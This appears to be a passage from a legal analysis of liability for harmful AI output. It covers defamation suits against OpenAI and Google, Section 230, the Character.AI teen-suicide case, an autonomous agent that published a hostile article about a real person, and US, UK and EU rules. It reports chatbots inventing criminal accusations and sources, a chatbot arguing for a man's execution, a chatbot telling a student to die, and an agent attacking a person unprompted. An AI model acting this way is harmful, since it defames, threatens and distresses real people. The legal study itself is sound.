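Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit that did not involve Walters, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that the claim was false. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

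In Walters v. OpenAI, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings, he knew that ChatGPT invented things, and the lawsuit he asked about was newer than the model's training data. The court also found no fault by OpenAI under either the negligence or the actual malice standard. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

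The court's reasoning on negligence matters most for other cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system that it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert. Goldman points out that measuring care by industry practice favours OpenAI, because as the market leader it largely sets that practice.

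Walters would probably have lost in England too, even though a claimant there doesn't have to prove fault and the defendant has to prove that the statement is true. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which Tedone thinks would be difficult to show when the only person who saw the statement didn't believe it. She also doubts that warnings will keep protecting companies as people come to trust chatbots more.

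### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, appears to have a stronger case. He sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. The statements included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had a criminal record and that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says the tools invented all the statements and the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any of the statements were true.

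On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual claims and ask only whether the claimant could conceivably win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed anyone.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the ruling | After both sides had gathered evidence | Before either side had |
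| Who saw the statements | One journalist, who did not believe them | According to the complaint, Starbuck's children and colleagues, two strangers and many other users |
| Warnings about accuracy | The journalist had seen several | Not yet in evidence |
| Earlier complaints to the company | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect this error | Posts on X from 2023, then two letters to Google's lawyers in July and August 2025 |
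| Harm | None, by Walters's own admission | Distress and fear of attack |

On publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. Adams thought it enough that two people, one of whom apparently believed that Starbuck had been at the Capitol, had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. She also gave weight to his allegation that the AI had produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying. Adams held that, without evidence, she could not rule out that the system tracks its users and that its output on this point was true.

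That number would be poor evidence at a trial. A language model can make up a precise figure just as it can make up a criminal conviction, and nothing in the ruling indicates that this one had access to Google's records. Google's logs could show how many people saw each statement. The same caution applies to another alleged admission, that Google deliberately engineered the system to damage people its executives disliked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but let it stand until the parties have exchanged evidence.

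To prove actual malice, Starbuck has to show that the individuals responsible for the publication knew the statements were false or disregarded the risk that they were. American courts look to individuals because a company has no mind of its own. His best evidence is the two letters that reached Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements. If the letters listed the same accusations, and the people who could have blocked those accusations did nothing, those people arguably knew they were false. But the letters were not before the court. Google argued that telling its lawyers was different from telling the engineers in charge. Adams was not prepared to exclude the lawyers from the responsible group, because managing such a system is "certainly a team effort".

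Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion. She also did not decide who at Google was responsible, or whether Delaware or Tennessee law applies. She left the effect of Google's warnings for later because nobody had shown which users saw them. The ruling treats the 2023 statements of Google's older chatbot, Bard, only as background that might show what Google knew, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes Google as potentially liable for them, including arguments for executing Starbuck. According to the complaint, Bard argued for his execution "when asked", so that part was directed abuse.

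The two cases are compatible. Walters could not show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect a false claim about him, whereas Starbuck says he complained to Google repeatedly. If he wins on that basis, a company might owe nothing for the first false accusation about a person, but could owe substantial damages for any that follow a specific complaint.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

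Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason Americans can seldom sue a social network over its users' posts. It provides that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The Act defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Section 230 doesn't protect a service from federal criminal charges.

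The dispute is over who provides a chatbot's answer. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks the law does not cover chatbots, and it likewise describes the chatbot as the speaker. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, takes the same position. The lawyer Jess Miers, by contrast, has argued that the user should be liable because the output depends "entirely upon" what the user asks for. According to GZERO Media, she concedes that this would be hard to prove in court.

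Miers's argument works much better for directed abuse. Someone who types a false accusation and asks a chatbot to make it more vivid has supplied the defamatory part. But when a student asks about grandparents and the chatbot tells him to die, he has supplied none of the abuse, and there is no obvious "other" provider except the people who wrote the training data. Even in the directed case, the system may have contributed enough to count as a co-author. For example, a man who writes "remove her clothes" under a photograph has chosen the victim and the idea, but Grok makes the picture.

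Courts have not yet settled the point. The rulings that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) collects concern neighbouring questions:

- In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts.
- In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court held that a platform may lose it by using AI to enhance or rewrite advertisements, depending on how much it contributed.
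- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the immunity did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child.

These rulings suggest that a company's protection weakens as its own system contributes more, and is weakest when a chatbot composes every word. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, perhaps because it doubted the argument or was saving it for later. The Tennessee teenagers' suit could be a better test, as Miller (2026) suggests in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, because a user did ask for the images in that case.

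Congress could settle the matter. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no Section 230 immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) concludes from recent cases that judges are becoming more reluctant to apply the immunity at an early stage. This casts doubt on a prediction by Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), that without such a law courts would extend Section 230 "as far as possible".

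### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability and negligence claims do not require a court to decide who spoke, because they concern how a company designed and released its system. The leading case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people and professionals. Some of the conversations were sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

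In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* As in Starbuck's case, the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker of a defective product was careless. The defendants said that the app was a service. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected claims that a video game's story inspired a killing. The judge therefore treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting harmful content and the human mannerisms of the characters, but not where they arose from the ideas that the characters expressed.

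This division is hard to apply to a language model. In a video game, writers compose the story and engineers build the software that displays it, but a chatbot's training is much of its design and also determines what its characters say. A claimant can avoid this difficulty by pointing to something separate from the text, such as a missing filter or a setting that users could not change. Reddy could argue that Gemini's filters failed, but would have more trouble arguing that the sentence itself was a defective product.

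On negligence, the judge rejected the idea that the company had taken custody of the boy as a hospital does of a patient. But under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to take care if they can control that risk. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew of the dangers before they released the app was enough for the negligence claim to proceed.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a model express anything. If courts adopt that view, companies will find it hard to argue both that a message was protected expression and that nobody at the company meant to express it.

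The court dismissed one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and the conduct was directed at her son, not at her. The claims that survived included negligence and defective design, which don't require anyone at the company to have intended harm. A claim that Google had aided the app's maker also survived, because Google had allegedly supplied that company with computing services tailored to its needs.

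In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle the case and several similar suits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, as Jurist reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The 2025 order is therefore useful to other claimants at the start of a case, but no court decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

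### The operator who reviewed nothing

The law of agency does not recognise AI "agents" as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, Scott Shambaugh would have to show that the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun was personally at fault. An employer, by contrast, has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied that rule to software by analogy, the operator would be liable almost automatically, because writing blog posts and answering comments were the agent's assigned tasks.

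Operators are also unlikely to avoid liability by calling the software a separate actor. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline told a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for failing to make sure that the chatbot was accurate.

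#### How careful is careful enough?

American judges sometimes express negligence as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

where P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Take the invented agent that makes 73,000 steps a year with a 1 in 100,000 chance of abuse at each. It commits 0.73 abusive acts a year on average, and review that catches 90% of them prevents about 0.66. If the agent sends or publishes four things a day and each takes ten seconds to check, review costs the operator about four hours a year. At $50 an hour, that is roughly $200. Skipping it would be careless if an average abusive act did more than about $310 of damage.

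A court would not calculate so precisely, and nobody knows the real rates. But reading a few posts a day takes little time, so an operator who lets an agent publish unreviewed posts about real people has a weak argument that review was too much trouble. A better defence would be that nobody could have foreseen an attack, though that is less believable now that the MJ Rathbun case is well known than it was in February 2026.

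The harder problem for the target is the type of damage, because negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and many courts are reluctant to award money for distress or a damaged reputation alone. Shambaugh would probably have to rely on defamation. The agent's remark about his "insecurity" is likely to count as opinion, which is not actionable, but invented details presented as fact could be. If a court considered him a private figure, he would need to show only that the operator was negligent about whether the statements were true.

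MJ Rathbun's operator did not read the article before it appeared, but that may not be a full defense. American defamation law can treat someone as a publisher if they know that a defamatory statement is displayed on property they control and unreasonably leave it there. The operator knew of the hostile reaction but left the article online. The operator might invoke Section 230, which protects users as well as services, by claiming that the model's developer provided the text. This argument would be novel, and the persona file and the agent's assigned tasks would count against it.

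#### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. "Used" covers private operators as well as companies. AB 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

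The law creates no new right to sue, so the target still has to prove negligence, defamation or some other wrong. *Civil Code section 1714.46* also expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. An operator in California could not use an agent's autonomy as a defence in itself, but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to attack anyone. The dispute would then be about what people knew and did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), had identified unforeseeable behaviour as the reason courts might struggle with autonomous systems, and the law leaves that difficulty largely unresolved.

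In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a form of company with its own legal personality for businesses that AI systems run autonomously, Claims Journal reports. Someone targeted by an AI agent could then sue the company that ran it. But unless the law also required insurance or minimum assets, an operator might use such a company to protect their own money from such claims.

### British, European and state rules

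Regulators can act without waiting for the target of abuse to sue. Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can therefore investigate what Grok posts on X. The original Act does not cover a private conversation with a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share its replies, even if the chatbot threatens its user. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover threats and illegal images, but not cruel messages that are legal.

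In the European Union, the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines, so it reaches Grok through X but fits private chats poorly. The AI Act's new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images goes further than the British offences in one respect, because it can apply to a provider that neglected safety measures, not only to a person who wanted the image. For false accusations such as the one against Holmen, data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whatever they intended.

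A revised EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Someone who developed a diagnosed illness because a companion chatbot harassed them could claim under it without proving carelessness, but humiliation alone would not be enough. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, so it would not help a person in Shambaugh's position claim against the makers of a free agent program.

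American states use different tests for liability. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so a company whose chatbot does this by accident does not violate it. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the same month, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users the company knows are minors or telling them to take part in sexual acts. Injured users can sue without proving that the company intended the chatbot's output. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would set a test between these two by punishing companies that offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it may solicit minors for sexual conduct.

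### Which tests depend on human intent

| What the law asks about the defendant | Examples | Effect on unrequested abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Did they intend the harm, know of it or consciously disregard the risk? | Cyberstalking, criminal threats, defamation of public figures, aiding and abetting, the Texas law | Usually out of reach until someone has warned the company or operator |
| Should they have taken more care? | Negligence, defamation of private individuals, California's companion law, English harassment law | Within reach if the abuse was foreseeable |
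| Was the product defective or the content unlawful, whatever they intended? | Strict product liability, English defamation law, EU rules on accurate data | Within reach, but only for certain kinds of harm |

Intent therefore decides most criminal cases but comparatively few civil ones. For unrequested abuse, the type of injury often matters more. The law has remedies for a false accusation, a sexual image, a physical injury and sometimes a diagnosed illness. The message that told Reddy to die fits none of these categories. It contained no false statement of fact about him, and he reported fright rather than illness. No one is known to have intended the message, and under most of the rules above, Google would owe him nothing for it. A person who deliberately and repeatedly sent him the same words could go to prison.
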